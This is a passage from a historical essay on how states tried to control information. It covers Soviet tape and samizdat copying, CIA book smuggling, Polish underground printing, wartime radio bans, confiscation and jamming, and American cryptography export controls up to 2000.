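The Soviet state made magnitizdat possible by selling people tape recorders. According to *Songs to Seven Strings*, its factories made 128,000 reel-to-reel recorders in 1960, nearly half a million in 1965 and more than a million a year by the end of the decade. If output rose steadily, they made roughly five million in ten years. The recorders were of poor quality, and the tape was worse. After a song had been copied several times on recorders that ran at different speeds, a baritone could sound like a contralto.

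People mostly used tape recorders to copy music that was scarce in the shops, especially Western pop. But they also recorded poets who sang their own verses to a guitar, such as Galich, Bulat Okudzhava and Vladimir Vysotsky. In *Refrains of Dissent*, Sargent reports Vladimir Kovner's memory of a 1961 session with Okudzhava, where twenty friends gathered in a communal apartment with a couple of recorders. In 1977–78, a Paris publisher issued a collection of about 950 songs from tapes that emigrants had brought out of the Soviet Union.

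Copying a tape needed only two recorders and a cable. It took as long as the tape lasted, but the recorders could run unattended, whereas a typist had to work for every page. A typist could also make only five legible copies at a time, while one tape could supply any number of others. Tape copying also bypassed the factory, where a censor could stop a gramophone record.

The methods that police used against typists would not have helped much against people who copied songs on tape. There is no sign that the Soviet authorities registered tape recorders, and by the time the songs were circulating widely, a register would have had to cover millions of lawfully bought machines. Anyone could recognise the voice of a singer like Vysotsky, but a tape carried no trace of its copyist that police could have checked against a file.

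The state, however, barely tried to control magnitizdat, so its spread is not an example of a control that collapsed. Time's *Soviet Union* reported that the practice, unlike samizdat, was not illegal and that nobody was known to have gone to prison for it. About a third of the songs in the Paris collection had probably appeared in print in the Soviet Union. Most of the rest were melancholy or funny rather than hostile to the government. Officials' children played the tapes. The authorities might have reacted differently if people had used the recorders to spread calls for strikes.

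### Books from abroad

Writers who could not publish at home could send a manuscript to a foreign press, and travellers might bring the printed book back. A single smuggled copy could then circulate in samizdat. With a camera and enough photographic paper, a reader could make any number of copies, though they were bulky. The author was the first to bear the risk. A Soviet court convicted Andrei Sinyavsky and Yuli Daniel under Article 70, the law against anti-Soviet agitation, after they published stories abroad.

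The United States paid for much of the supply. David Robarge (2025), the CIA's chief historian, dates the agency's secret book programme from July 1956 to September 1991 and credits it with delivering as many as 10 million volumes to the Soviet bloc. Peace Magazine's *The CIA Book Club* puts the programme's cost at $2.7 million in its most expensive year. Baldyga (2013), a former American diplomat reviewing Alfred Reisch's history of the programme, writes that front organisations posted books to people and institutions, gave them to Eastern travellers visiting the West, and found volunteers to carry them in. The most openly political books went with travellers and couriers, because the censors opened the post. Some carriers hid miniature editions in food tins or musicians' scores.

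Relatively few of these books went to the Soviet Union. Bedford Publishing, the front company that sent books there, began with $10,000 and supplied works by Joyce, Orwell, Pasternak and Nabokov, according to The Independent. The 2014 obituary of Isaac Patch, who ran Bedford, cites an estimate that the company and its successors supplied more than a million books over the decades. Over 35 years, a million books is fewer than 30,000 a year, or about one new book a year for every 9,000 people.

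The CIA tried to find out whether recipients read the books its programme gave away. In the second half of 1978 one distributor's network gave 5,830 books to Soviet citizens, who acknowledged 4,112 of them by letter or in person, according to *QRPLUMB Vol. 3 (Development and Plans, 1978-81)*, a declassified CIA file. Travellers read another 752 while in the West and handed them back. Together these make up 83 per cent of the books, but some people who acknowledged a book in person may only have accepted it abroad, and the figures do not show how many books got past Soviet customs. The CIA and Reisch, who worked on the programme for fifteen years, also had reason to think well of it.

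Soviet-bloc governments took the books seriously enough to employ thousands of postal and border officials to intercept them. In December 1976 the KGB's chairman, Yuri Andropov, reported to the Politburo that Western books and newspapers were having a bad influence on students. Two years earlier, Baldyga had taken Andropov's son Igor to lunch in Poland and learned that he enjoyed American novels.

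According to *Songs to Seven Strings*, the authorities could not check every item of mail but still kept the inflow within limits they would accept, mainly through fear. A Soviet traveller expected a search at the border and knew that a confiscated book would go on his record and might prevent his next trip. Anyone found with certain titles, such as those of the émigré press Posev in Frankfurt, faced prison.

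### Readers, prosecutions and two verdicts

Nobody has a reliable figure for samizdat's readership in the Soviet Union. Parisi (2015) describes its writers and readers across the bloc as perhaps not very numerous but certainly active, and Komaromi's database lists about 300 samizdat journals. The Chronicle circulated most widely. If each of its 258 hypothetical copies had ten readers, about 2,600 people saw an issue. Even twenty times that number would be about one person in 5,000. Foreign radio stations that read samizdat on air reached many more people.

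Gateway to Russia reports more than 8,000 convictions between 1956 and 1987 under Articles 70 and 190-1, the two laws used most against samizdat. The total, about 250 a year, includes people convicted for other kinds of speech. Warnings were far more common than trials, as the KGB's 1975 figures for anonymous writers show.

One view is that the controls failed, because Soviet readers got *Doctor Zhivago* and *The Gulag Archipelago* long before any Soviet publisher would print them, and because the Chronicle documented what the government wanted to hide. Some dissidents went further and held that samizdat helped bring the system down. Komaromi thinks this heroic version idealises a much more varied culture, in which many people simply wanted to read poetry. Another view is that the controls succeeded, because banned texts stayed within small circles of acquaintances, the KGB eventually closed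 the Chronicle, and independent publishing took off only when Gorbachev relaxed censorship in the late 1980s.

The controls look more successful when judged by how many people read banned texts. Locked copiers, fear of arrest and the labour of typing limited readership to a determined minority. Low demand does not explain this well, since independent publishing grew quickly once the danger passed. But the number of paper copies matters less for news than for novels. One typescript of the Chronicle that reached a foreign broadcaster could spread news further than all the carbon copies in Moscow. The controls were much better at limiting copying than at keeping information in the country, as the KGB never managed to stop every typescript at the border.

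### Poland's underground presses

Polish opponents of the regime also started with typewriters. When the Workers' Defence Committee, KOR, formed in 1976 to help workers whom the state was punishing for protests, its members argued over whether to keep retyping texts or get printing equipment. Private citizens could not legally own such equipment, and the historian Siobhan Doucette recounts that Jacek Kuroń, KOR's best-known member, feared it would give the government a pretext to crush the group. Others also liked that retyping involved readers. Antoni Macierewicz wanted to print, and his side won.

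According to Bertram's *A Community in print*, dissidents smuggled in a small duplicator from the West and bought four more at a US Embassy sale. In autumn 1977 the underground publisher NOWA secretly printed 3,000 copies of a novel by Tadeusz Konwicki at a state printing house, which became a common method. Printers made ink with washing detergent and got paper from state shops. Publishers sold their work to finance the next issue, and later set up an insurance scheme that paid out when the police seized supplies or courts imposed fines.

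Doucette gives an estimate of 200,000 readers before August 1980, when strikes led to the legal trade union Solidarity. The government declared martial law in December 1981, and the police seized most of the union's printing equipment. Activists went back to typewriters for a few weeks. In February 1982 some of them started the weekly *Tygodnik Mazowsze*, which had published 290 issues by April 1989, according to Olaszek's study of the paper. One of its editors, Helena Łuczywo, estimated that 80 per cent of their energy went into avoiding the police and keeping the network going. A participant told Journalism Is Not a Crime that couriers carried each issue on microfilm to printers around the country, who made between 20,000 and 50,000 copies. At five copies per typing, Soviet typists would have needed 4,000 typings a week to match even the lower figure.

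Between 1976 and 1989 the Polish underground press produced more than 6,500 books and at least 5,500 periodicals, far more than the underground press of any other Soviet-bloc country. By 1989 it had two to three million regular readers, according to Doucette, although the regime was by then negotiating with the opposition. Western help mattered, and English (2025), in *The book smugglers who helped topple the Soviet empire*, considers Poland the CIA book programme's greatest success. Robarge objects that much of what English describes belonged to a separate CIA operation to support the opposition.

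Printing machines alone cannot explain Poland's difference from the Soviet Union, since Poles had to smuggle, buy or build them illegally. Bertram points to Poland's long tradition of conspiracy under foreign rule and to milder repression. In the 1970s the government held back partly because it feared losing Western loans. The secret police preferred infiltrating the underground to destroying it, and their agents even ran some of its publishing houses, though they never controlled all of it. Kuroń's fear that machines would provoke a crackdown proved exaggerated in Poland, but it would probably have been justified in the Soviet Union, where the KGB imprisoned people for producing the Chronicle on ordinary typewriters.

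## Confiscating radios, banning listening and jamming broadcasts

Once a foreign station had a typescript from Moscow, it could read the text to anyone in the Soviet Union with a short-wave radio. Police can find a secret transmitter by taking bearings on its signal, but a receiver gives off almost nothing detectable from the street. Listening also left no copy, so the police had no typescript to match to a typewriter or tape to seize. To catch a listener, they had to overhear the radio or hear about it from someone who had.

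Governments tried to get round this difficulty by punishing people for listening, limiting what radios could receive, confiscating them and jamming broadcasts.

### Germany's ban on foreign stations

On 1 September 1939, the day Germany invaded Poland, the propaganda minister Joseph Goebbels drafted a decree that made it a crime to listen to foreign stations. The *Decree on Extraordinary Radio Measures* (German History in Documents and Images, 1939) punished deliberate listening with penal servitude, or ordinary prison in less serious cases, and confiscation of the radio. It allowed the death penalty, in especially serious cases, for spreading foreign news that might weaken the nation's resistance. The justice minister Franz Gürtner raised the "gravest reservations" the same day, but the decree went ahead (Latour, *Goebbels' „Außerordentliche Rundfunkmaßnahmen“*, 1963).

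The ban covered stations in neutral countries and even in Italy, Germany's ally. According to the historian Hensle in *Strafurteilen zum Trotz, sein Ohr dem Ausland geliehen*, the special court in Freiburg, near the Swiss border, sentenced a 41-year-old woman to eight months in prison although the judges believed she had only wanted to hear music.

Only the Gestapo, the political police, could start a prosecution, but it relied on denunciations because most people listened at home and took some care. About half of the Freiburg cases began with a denunciation, and Hensle thinks the true share was higher. One soldier who was trying to evict his tenants wrote from hospital asking the Gestapo to eavesdrop at their window at night, and the prosecution that followed left the flat vacant. Another man reported his neighbours after a quarrel, and the court sent him to prison too because he had listened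 with them ten months earlier. Hensle suspects that stories of informers being punished made other people less willing to inform.

The Gestapo arrested about 2,200 people in the first ten months, according to German History in Documents and Images' *Verordnung des Ministerrates für die Reichsverteidigung über außerordentliche Rundfunkmaßnahmen* (1939). Goebbels wrote in his diary on 14 December 1939 that Germans were listening to foreign stations a great deal, and he planned to have some draconian sentences passed and published. The next day a special court sentenced a lathe operator to four years' penal servitude for listening on 7 September, the day the decree appeared in the official gazette, and on 8 September. The verdict is reprinted in *NS-Justiz SED-Justiz*.

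Sentences in Freiburg were usually lighter, averaging under a year for simple listening in less serious cases. Hensle calls it a legend that Germans could lose their lives merely for listening, at least in the special courts. The justice ministry listed 5,336 death sentences for 1943, 11 of them for radio crimes, although the People's Court may have recorded other radio cases as treason. Some listeners died without being sentenced to death, including a Freiburg health-insurance official who died in Dachau after the Gestapo sent him there at the end of his prison term.

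German courts convicted a few thousand people of radio crimes during the war. British estimates, based on observers with direct or indirect experience of Germany, put the BBC's audience there at one to three million. If there were 4,000 convictions, and all were for listening to the BBC, a listener's chance of being convicted over the whole war was between 1 in 250 and 1 in 750. The actual chance was lower, because many of those convicted had listened to other stations. But the Gestapo dropped more than half of its radio cases or settled them itself with a warning, a few weeks in custody or confiscation of the radio, so more people got into trouble with the police than were convicted.

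The audience figures are unreliable, because no one could survey listeners during the war. In early summer 1945, when admitting to foreign listening was safe and perhaps even useful, the US Army questioned 666 people in Hesse. Of those who said they had listened, 23 per cent said the battle of Stalingrad had prompted them to start. The survey also counted Radio Luxembourg as a foreign station, although Germany had controlled it until September 1944.

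The ban probably kept many people from listening often or telling others what they had heard, but it worked poorly when they badly wanted news. In May 1941 Hitler's deputy, Rudolf Hess, flew to Britain, and the German government took three days to explain it. Party officials in Brandenburg reported that hundreds of people in every district were listening to foreign stations and that arresting them all would empty the workplaces. During the Battle of Stalingrad, Soviet radio read out the names of captured German soldiers, so worried families listened to Moscow if their sets could receive it.

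### Radios with limited reception

In the summer of 1941 the Nazi Party had its block wardens distribute a card that fitted behind a radio's tuning knob and warned against listening to foreign stations. The security service reported that people found it insulting, and its Munich office feared that some would use the card to hide their own listening or learn from it that their radios could receive foreign stations. Officials then considered limiting radios to certain stations or removing the short-wave parts, but gave up because of the work and expense.

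They would hardly have considered this if the People's Receiver, a cheap radio that the regime promoted from 1933, had been unable to pick up foreign broadcasts. It had no lock on foreign frequencies, and it could receive a strong station across the border, and more distant ones at night, when medium waves travel further. German History in Documents and Images' *Decree by the Ministerial Council for the Defense of the Reich* (1939) repeats the common belief that the set's limited range prevented owners from tuning in to foreign broadcasts. The set was simple and insensitive, and Hensle agrees that it was usually not good enough for stations such as Radio Moscow, which Germany jammed. But in parts of south-west Germany the Swiss station Beromünster came in better than Stuttgart, which also closed down in the evening so as not to guide Allied bombers. Beromünster accounted for 61 per cent of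 the foreign listening in the Freiburg files. Germans also owned many other kinds of radio, and had more than 12 million sets in all by 1939.

Other governments restricted which stations people could hear. In the Dutch East Indies under Japanese occupation, residents had to take their radios to a technician, who removed part of the short-wave circuit. People called this "castration", according to Radiomuseum's *Radios confiscated in US during WWII*. In the Soviet Union, the state installed loudspeakers in public places because private receivers were too expensive, according to the collector's site vintageradio.nl. The system grew into a network of loudspeakers in homes and workplaces, connected by wire to a relay station. Listeners could turn the sound down but could not choose a foreign station. North Korea sells radios with the dial fixed to state stations, so people who want foreign programmes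 have to alter them or find a smuggled set.

Such limits cost little to enforce if the state controls what the factories make and few people already own a better radio, but owners can undo them. Soviet factories generally left the shortest of the short-wave bands off radios for the home market. A memorandum to party leaders in the Wilson Center Digital Archive reported that people in Georgia, Azerbaijan, Moscow and elsewhere were altering their sets on a massive scale to hear foreign stations. The country had up to 20 million radios that could receive them. Wired loudspeakers were much harder to get round, because they contained no radio to alter.

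### Taking the sets away

Confiscating radios makes a listening ban easier to enforce, because police can rarely observe someone listening but can find an illegally kept radio in a search. Valve radios were bulky, and a person who listened for fifteen minutes a day had to keep the set hidden day and night.

The Soviet government confiscated its citizens' wireless sets for the duration of the war. On 11 October 1941 the party ruled that people could use radios only for group listening in the presence of "responsible" comrades, according to The World War II Multimedia Database's *World War II Radio in the Soviet Union*. Without a count of the sets collected, it is hard to say how many people kept one. The confiscation did little to reduce the government's own audience, because most Soviet listeners depended on wired loudspeakers, which kept working.

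On 2 August 1941 the German occupiers of Norway confiscated all radios except those of members of Vidkun Quisling's Nazi party, according to the chronology *August 1941*. Three days later, *Unrest in Norway* (Ashburton Guardian, 1941) reported that the Germans might seize more than 100,000. *Broadcasting in Norway* (New Zealand Listener, 1940) gives 191,378 radio licences at the start of 1936, growing by at least ten thousand a year, so seizing 100,000 sets would have left about half or more in Norwegian homes. The 100,000 figure was a forecast, so the number the Germans actually collected may have been different.

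In the Netherlands, the Germans took the radios of Jews in 1941 and those of the rest of the population in 1943 (EHRI, *Vordering van radio's van Joden in 1941 en van de overige bevolking*). They particularly wanted to stop people listening to Radio Oranje, the Dutch exile government's fifteen-minute programme, broadcast from London every evening. They had already jammed it on long and medium wave, the only bands most Dutch radios covered, and listeners had made frames to reduce the noise, which they called "Kraut filters" (tweedewereldoorlog.nl, *'Kraut Filter'*). After the order of 13 May 1943, according to the Crypto Museum, anyone who kept a radio risked a high fine or worse.

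The Germans collected 840,000 of about 1.2 million Dutch radios, or 70 per cent, according to *Beschlagnahmung Radiogeräte*. *Blessed Radio*, on tweedewereldoorlog.nl, estimates 800,000, or two-thirds. Owners therefore kept between 360,000 and 400,000, many in cupboards or under floorboards, and some people built simple radios of their own.

These totals somewhat exaggerate the effect, because people sometimes handed in an old, discarded set and kept a good one. Paul Budde History's *War Year 1943* reports that in the small town of Ootmarsum, 127 people answered the first call, and a second call that ran until October brought in only three more sets. A town hall employee had seen the secret letter announcing the confiscation and warned people in advance, and he almost lost his life for it.

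### Why it worked under occupation

Confiscation was the only method in this section that removed two-thirds of radios within a few months. It could begin without a network of informers because most owners brought their radios to the town hall themselves. An occupying army could make severe threats without worrying about losing the owners' support.

Some news still got through. One hidden radio could supply an illegal bulletin with hundreds of readers, and a Dutch blog post, *Today in Dutch WWII history* (2011), describes an enormous increase in these bulletins from 1943, though not enough to meet demand. On German-occupied Guernsey, which lost its radios in November 1940, people at first had no way to check rumours. According to history.gg, this changed when an underground news sheet appeared. Confiscation therefore kept outside news from the islanders for a time, but not for the whole war.

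By confiscating radios, the Germans also lost listeners for their own broadcasts. Since January 1941 they had run a single Dutch station, supervised by the Dutch Nazi party, the NSB. After the confiscation, the station could legally reach only people with a special licence and subscribers to wired radio. In Ootmarsum the authorities gave some radios back to café owners and NSB members, so the propaganda there went mainly to cafés and to people who already agreed with it. Ordinary families lost radios they had often saved for years to buy, and Dutch owners did not get their sets back until 1945.

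In February 1943 Robert Wagner, the Nazi Party chief in Baden, proposed taking radios within Germany from everyone who did not actively support the state. He had already ordered the seizure of up to a third of the radios in Alsace, which he also governed, and thought that seizing a tenth of those in Germany would be enough to make an example. Goebbels wrote in March that this would be disastrous because the regime would lose its best means of leading the people. In May the Germans ordered the Dutch to hand in their radios. They had just put down large strikes in the Netherlands and had little hope left of winning the population over, so they had little propaganda influence to lose.

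### How the Soviet bloc jammed broadcasts

After the war the Soviet Union let people have radios again and tried to drown out foreign stations. It began jamming the Voice of America (VOA), the US government's station, on 3 February 1948, and the BBC in April. NeMoskva (2026) puts the network at 350 jammers in 1949 and 600 a year later. By April 1967, ten foreign stations were broadcasting in Russian for a total of about 60 hours a day, according to a memo from the state broadcaster to the party (Wilson Center Digital Archive, *Gosteleradio Memo to CPSU Central Committee, 'Ideological Subversion on the Airwaves'*, 1967).

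*Radio Jamming in the Soviet Union* (Pleikys, 2006) describes two kinds of jammer. Local jammers sent noise along the ground for about 30 kilometres, enough to cover a city, and a typical site had 10 to 20 transmitters. Long-distance jammers bounced noise off the ionosphere, a layer of electrically charged gas high in the atmosphere that reflects short waves back to earth. A powerful one could reach listeners 500 to 3,000 kilometres away, in the same way that a station in Munich could reach Moscow.

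Operators, most of them women, scanned the short-wave bands at monitoring posts several kilometres from the transmitters. When they could hear a station on the list, they telephoned the transmitter staff with the frequency to block. At first the jammers mostly sent a rough electronic noise. From 1964 they also sent a distorted version of the Soviet station Mayak, and from 1976 a recording of a man's and a woman's voice mixed, which masked speech better.

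Stations exploited gaps in the jamming. Higher shortwave frequencies travel furthest while the sun is on the ionosphere, but after dark they pass through it into space. In the evening, a broadcaster could therefore still use a frequency that no longer worked for a jammer thousands of kilometres to the east, where night had already fallen. Radio Beijing shifted its frequency slightly during programmes and several times broadcast in Russian backwards. The Soviets did not jam the backwards broadcasts, but monitors in Moscow taped them, reversed the recordings and sent transcripts to the KGB.

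Listeners outside the cities had the best chance of hearing foreign stations. The *Memorandum to Central Committee from Politburo Members Ligachev and Chebrikov on Jamming* (September 1986) reported that long-distance jamming centres covered about 30 per cent of Soviet territory and that local ones protected 81 cities, to a distance of up to 30 kilometres. Circles of that size cover about 1 per cent of the country, although many of its educated readers lived there. Soviet Ukraine had 307 transmitters in 1982, 72 of them in Kyiv, but officials admitted in Lviv Center's *Ministry of Communications of the Ukrainian SSR on Jamming Foreign Radio Stations* (1982) that people beyond the cities could still hear the stations. Jamming had gaps even in the cities, and the KGB had listed them by time and frequency in Wilson Center Digital Archive's *KGB Report, 'On the State of Jamming anti-Soviet Radio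 Programs'* (1959).

Poland allows a comparison of the two kinds of jamming. In November 1956 the Polish government officially stopped jamming from its own territory, while Soviet and Czechoslovak transmitters kept jamming Polish-language programmes. Radio Free Europe found that its Polish programmes became much easier to understand.

### What jamming cost

Ligachev and Chebrikov gave the total power of the Soviet network as about 40,000 kilowatts. Pleikys counts at least 1,600 transmitters at about 120 sites in the Soviet Union, Czechoslovakia and Bulgaria when jamming ended. A supervisor at the Kaunas jammer in Lithuania complained in 1975 about shortages of parts and a leaking roof, so the spending did not always keep the stations in good repair. The jammers also interfered with Soviet television, radio, tape recorders and record players, which affected people who never listened to a foreign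 station.

Parta (2007), in *Trends in Listening to Western Broadcasters in the USSR*, writes that jamming cost the Soviet Union considerably more than the broadcasts cost the West. This is plausible, since every programme needed jammers near many cities. But no one has published full Soviet accounts, and the Association for International Broadcasting (AIB 2020) calls the claim a theory. Jamming also raised the broadcasters' costs. In 1982 Radio Free Europe's engineers called for at least four transmitters for each jammed programme on each beam.

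Jamming could also provoke retaliation that harmed the Soviet government. The VOA ran a one-megawatt transmitter in Munich on 173 kilohertz, a long-wave frequency that an international plan had assigned to the Soviet Union. The transmitter went off the air soon after the Soviets stopped jamming the VOA in 1963, came back when they resumed in 1968, and went off again when they stopped in 1973.

### How many people still listened

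Parta ran audience research for Radio Liberty, the American station aimed at the Soviet Union, but could not survey people inside the country. So from 1970 his researchers interviewed Soviet citizens travelling in the West. The state let few people travel and chose them carefully, so the researchers used a computer simulation developed at MIT to project the answers onto the whole adult population. Parta treats the early results as rough and trusts those from the 1980s more. The main weakness, even in the later results, is that travellers may have listened more than people of the same age and education who stayed home, and some may have hidden how much they listened.

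By these estimates, about a quarter of Soviet adults, or roughly 50 million people, heard a Western station each week for most of the 1980s. The VOA reached about 15 per cent. Radio Liberty, which the Soviets jammed without a break from its first day in March 1953, reached between 7 and 10 per cent.

The Soviet Union resumed jamming the VOA, the BBC and Germany's Deutsche Welle on 20 August 1980, according to the Cold War Radio Museum. The weekly audience had recovered to its 1980 level by 1984. But in a study from the early 1980s, 51 per cent of listeners said they tuned in less often than before, and they listened for shorter periods. Jamming thus reduced how much people heard much more than it reduced the number of listeners. This could still help a government keep listeners from following a long report on a trial, but it was far less effective than the German confiscation of radios from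 the Dutch.

The largest fall in the audience came without any new jamming. The share of adults who heard a Western station each week dropped from 25.6 per cent in 1985 to 18.9 per cent in 1986, as Soviet newspapers and broadcasts became livelier under Gorbachev. Parta suggests that if the authorities had similar figures, they may have decided it was safe to stop jamming. They stopped jamming the BBC in January 1987 and the VOA that May, which a foreign ministry spokesman called "an act of good will", according to the Los Angeles Times article *Soviets to Continue Jamming 2 Stations*.

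The Soviet Union stopped jamming Radio Liberty in late November 1988. The station's weekly audience rose from about 10 per cent of adults in 1988 to 16.8 per cent in the second half of 1989. This suggests that jamming had been keeping away up to 40 per cent of its potential listeners, but the political upheaval of 1989 also gave people more reason to listen. Most of the new listeners had switched from other Western stations, so the total audience for Western radio rose only slightly. Some of the old jammers became ordinary broadcasting stations, including Radio 7, a commercial station in Moscow.

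## American export controls on cryptography

During the Cold War, American intelligence agencies intercepted foreign communications and wanted to keep reading them. The United States therefore restricted exports of cryptography, the techniques for scrambling a message so that only someone with the right key can read it, for about fifty years. The controls caused little trouble while few people outside governments used cryptography, but in the 1990s ordinary software began to include it, and people could copy that software over the internet.

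### What a longer key is worth

An encryption program uses a key, in effect a secret number, to turn a message into text that looks random. In the simplest systems, the recipient uses the same key to recover the message. If the method is sound, an eavesdropper can do no better than try one key after another until readable text appears. Engineers measure a key's length in bits, each 0 or 1, so every extra bit doubles the number of keys to try.

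A 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion possible values, and a 56-bit key has about 72 quadrillion, or 65,536 times as many. In January 1996 an MIT undergraduate broke a 40-bit key in eight days on a single $83,000 graphics computer, according to the National Research Council's *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996), a study Congress had requested. The computer tested about 830,000 keys a second, so trying every 40-bit key would have taken 15 days and trying every 56-bit key about 2,700 years.

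People with more computers could break encryption much faster. In January 1997 the company RSA Data Security published several encrypted messages and offered prizes for breaking them. Ian Goldberg, a graduate student at Berkeley, found a 40-bit key in three and a half hours with about 250 computers. Another message used the government's own 56-bit Data Encryption Standard (DES). Thousands of volunteers pooled their computers over the internet and found its key in June, after trying about a quarter of the possible keys. In July 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, broke another DES message in 56 hours with a machine that cost less than $250,000.

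That machine tested around 90 billion keys a second, so it could have tried every 56-bit key in about nine days. A machine that tested 40-bit keys at the same speed would have needed 12 seconds to try them all. By 1998, a 40-bit key kept out only casual eavesdroppers, and a 56-bit key no longer protected anything worth a quarter of a million dollars to an attacker.

However, even weak encryption could hinder an intelligence agency, because its equipment has only a fraction of a second to decide whether an intercepted message is worth recording (Diffie and Landau, 2000, *The Export of Cryptography in the 20th Century and the 21st*). At an average of six seconds per message, the hypothetical machine for breaking 40-bit keys could have decrypted about 14,000 messages a day, enough to follow a suspect but far too few to sift through a country's traffic.

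### Encryption on the munitions list

After the Second World War, governments and armies bought almost all cryptographic equipment, and the United States put it on the Munitions List with its weapons. The market began to change after 1976, when Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published the idea of public-key cryptography, which uses one key to lock a message and a linked key to unlock it. People can publish the first key and keep the second private, so strangers can write to each other securely without first agreeing on a secret. But attackers can exploit the mathematical link between the keys, which is quicker than guessing, so public keys have to be hundreds of bits long.

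The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, at first hoped to restrain cryptography research. According to the National Research Council, an NSA employee unofficially warned an engineers' association that a talk by Hellman's group could break export law, but the speakers gave it anyway after consulting university lawyers. The NSA had hoped that a committee would recommend legal limits on publication, but the committee proposed only that researchers voluntarily send their papers to the agency.

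The government had more success controlling products. To export anything on the Munitions List, a company needed the State Department's approval, usually for a particular customer. The department had no deadline and could refuse on very general grounds, and the company could not challenge the decision in court. Firms much preferred the Commerce Department's list of goods with both civilian and military uses, where officials had to decide within 120 days and consider whether foreign firms already sold an equivalent.

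In 1992 the government agreed with the software industry to move mass-market programs to the Commerce list if their keys were no longer than 40 bits. Public keys in these programs could be up to 512 bits long. The National Research Council found no technical analysis behind the choice of 40 bits and thought it was probably a political compromise. Banks could get much stronger encryption for money transactions, because the government also wanted a secure financial system.

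Some of the rules were hard to defend. They covered software that contained no encryption if it was designed to let a foreign customer add some. They also required Americans who took encryption software abroad for their own use to get a temporary export licence. Hardly anyone defended this requirement, and officials agreed in February 1994 to drop it, but they took two years to do so.

### Weak software at home

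No law limited the encryption that Americans could use in the United States. But American software companies made about half their sales abroad, and marketing and supporting a second version of a product cost money. Selling two versions also made it clear to foreign customers that they were getting the worse one. Many firms therefore sold the same version, with weak encryption, everywhere.

Microsoft shipped Windows NT 4 around the world with a 40-bit cryptographic module. Americans could replace it with a stronger one, but the National Research Council expected that many would not. Netscape made two versions of its web browser. The one sold in American shops could use 128-bit keys, while the one on the internet had to meet the export limit because foreigners could download it. Most Americans used the download because it was more convenient. Another company removed all the cryptography from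 a product, including the identity-checking functions that it could have exported freely.

The government's licensing figures understated the effect of the controls. Officials told the committee that they approved nearly all applications, but companies answered that they did not apply when officials had informally told them to expect a refusal. Officials also measured delays from the formal application, which might come after long negotiations over changes to the product. One company was still waiting after more than a year for permission to use its own software to communicate with its foreign offices, although its government contacts had described approval as a rubber stamp.

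Diffie and Landau argue that the government came to value the controls at least as much for their effect on the American market as for their effect abroad. The FBI told the committee that the controls may have slowed sales of encryption in the United States. This shows that officials knew about the effect, though it does not prove they planned it.

### The Clipper chip

By 1993 the government was also openly trying to shape domestic encryption. On 16 April the White House announced the Clipper chip, which manufacturers could put into telephones to scramble calls. It used Skipjack, an NSA method with an 80-bit key. A panel of outside experts calculated that breaking Skipjack would become as cheap as breaking DES was then in 36 years. This figure follows from Skipjack's key being 24 bits longer than that of DES, if the cost of computing halves every 18 months.

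But the government would keep a copy of every chip's key, a system called key escrow. To prevent abuse, it would split each key between two agencies, which would release their halves to police with legal authority for a wiretap. With each call, the chip sent a block of data that identified the key. Using the chip was voluntary, and officials hoped large government orders would make it the standard.

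*Doomed to Repeat History* (Kehl, Wilson and Bankston, 2015), a paper from a think tank that campaigns for strong encryption, reports that only two of the 320 comments the standards agency received on the proposal were favourable. A poll in March 1994 found that 80 per cent of Americans opposed it. Critics did not trust the government to hold the keys, and they could not check Skipjack because it was secret. Companies disliked having to buy an expensive chip from a single supplier. Senator Patrick Leahy doubted that any sophisticated criminal would choose the one code to which the government held the keys.

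In mid-1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, found that users could keep the encryption and avoid the wiretap. A receiving chip checked the identifying data with a code of only 16 bits, so a computer would find a false block that passed after 65,536 attempts on average. Kehl and colleagues call this the final death blow. The flaw was embarrassing, but it harmed the police more than customers, some of whom might have liked a Clipper phone that the government could not tap. Lack of demand seems to explain Clipper's failure better. The government had adopted the technology as an official standard that February, and Diffie and Landau write that it found few takers.

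Officials then offered companies looser export rules if they built key escrow into their software, with private firms holding the keys. Foreign governments did not support the plan. In 1997 the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development declined to recommend key escrow, and a European Commission report rejected it. A group of leading cryptographers concluded that such systems would cost more and be less secure, because whoever held the keys would become a target.

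Under the Clipper plan, the government tried to control encryption through the manufacture of a chip, but companies could make telephones without it, and computer users could install free encryption programs. To close those gaps, the government would have had to ban other encryption, which it never seriously asked Congress to do.

### PGP and the printed source code

The best-known free program was PGP, short for Pretty Good Privacy, which the programmer Phil Zimmermann released in 1991. It encrypted e-mail with keys far longer than the export limit. Zimmermann said people should not use or download it outside the United States, but someone else posted it to an internet discussion group, where foreigners could easily get a copy. In 1993 he learned that he was the target of a criminal investigation for breaking the export laws. The Justice Department closed the case in January 1996 without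 charging him.

According to the National Research Council's reconstruction, officials pursued Philip Zimmermann, the author of PGP, because two copies of a good encryption program abroad were no threat to national security but 20 million might be. The export rules did not mention the number of users, so the government could only use a broad export ban against a program that was becoming popular. A conviction would not have removed the copies that people already had.

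During the investigation, MIT Press published PGP's source code as a book, in a typeface that scanners could read easily. The government did not try to stop it. Diffie and Landau suspect that this was why prosecutors gave up, since a jury might have wondered why Zimmermann was a criminal and the publisher was not. The government gave no reason for ending the investigation.

The State Department had taken the same position on another book after the engineer Phil Karn asked in 1994 whether he could export Bruce Schneier's *Applied Cryptography*, which contained printed source code, and a disk of the same code. The department allowed the book but not the disk. Cryptographers mocked the distinction by asking whether officials thought terrorists could not type. The National Research Council explained the reasoning more fairly, saying that the rule still created a barrier because typing in the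 code took an extra step and people would make mistakes.

The export controls were a real obstacle, but only one person or group had to get past them. In 1997 volunteers in Europe scanned more than 6,000 printed pages of source code for a version of the encryption program PGP, which its makers had legally exported as books, and corrected the errors. Everyone else could then download the finished program. Soviet typists who copied banned texts, by contrast, had to keep retyping them to make more copies.

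### From 40 bits to almost no limit

The government had also been retreating on commercial software since the 1992 agreement, in steps that usually came with conditions:

- In August 1995 it offered to ease exports of software with keys of up to 64 bits, provided that a third party held spare keys.
- At the end of 1996 it moved most commercial encryption from the Munitions List to the Commerce list. For the next two years, companies could export 56-bit products fairly freely if they promised to develop systems with "key recovery", a new name for escrow.
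- In September 1998 it dropped that condition for 56-bit products, two months after the Electronic Frontier Foundation had broken DES in 56 hours. Customers by then expected 128 bits.
- On 16 September 1999 Vice President Al Gore announced that key length would largely cease to matter. The new rules took effect on 14 January 2000.

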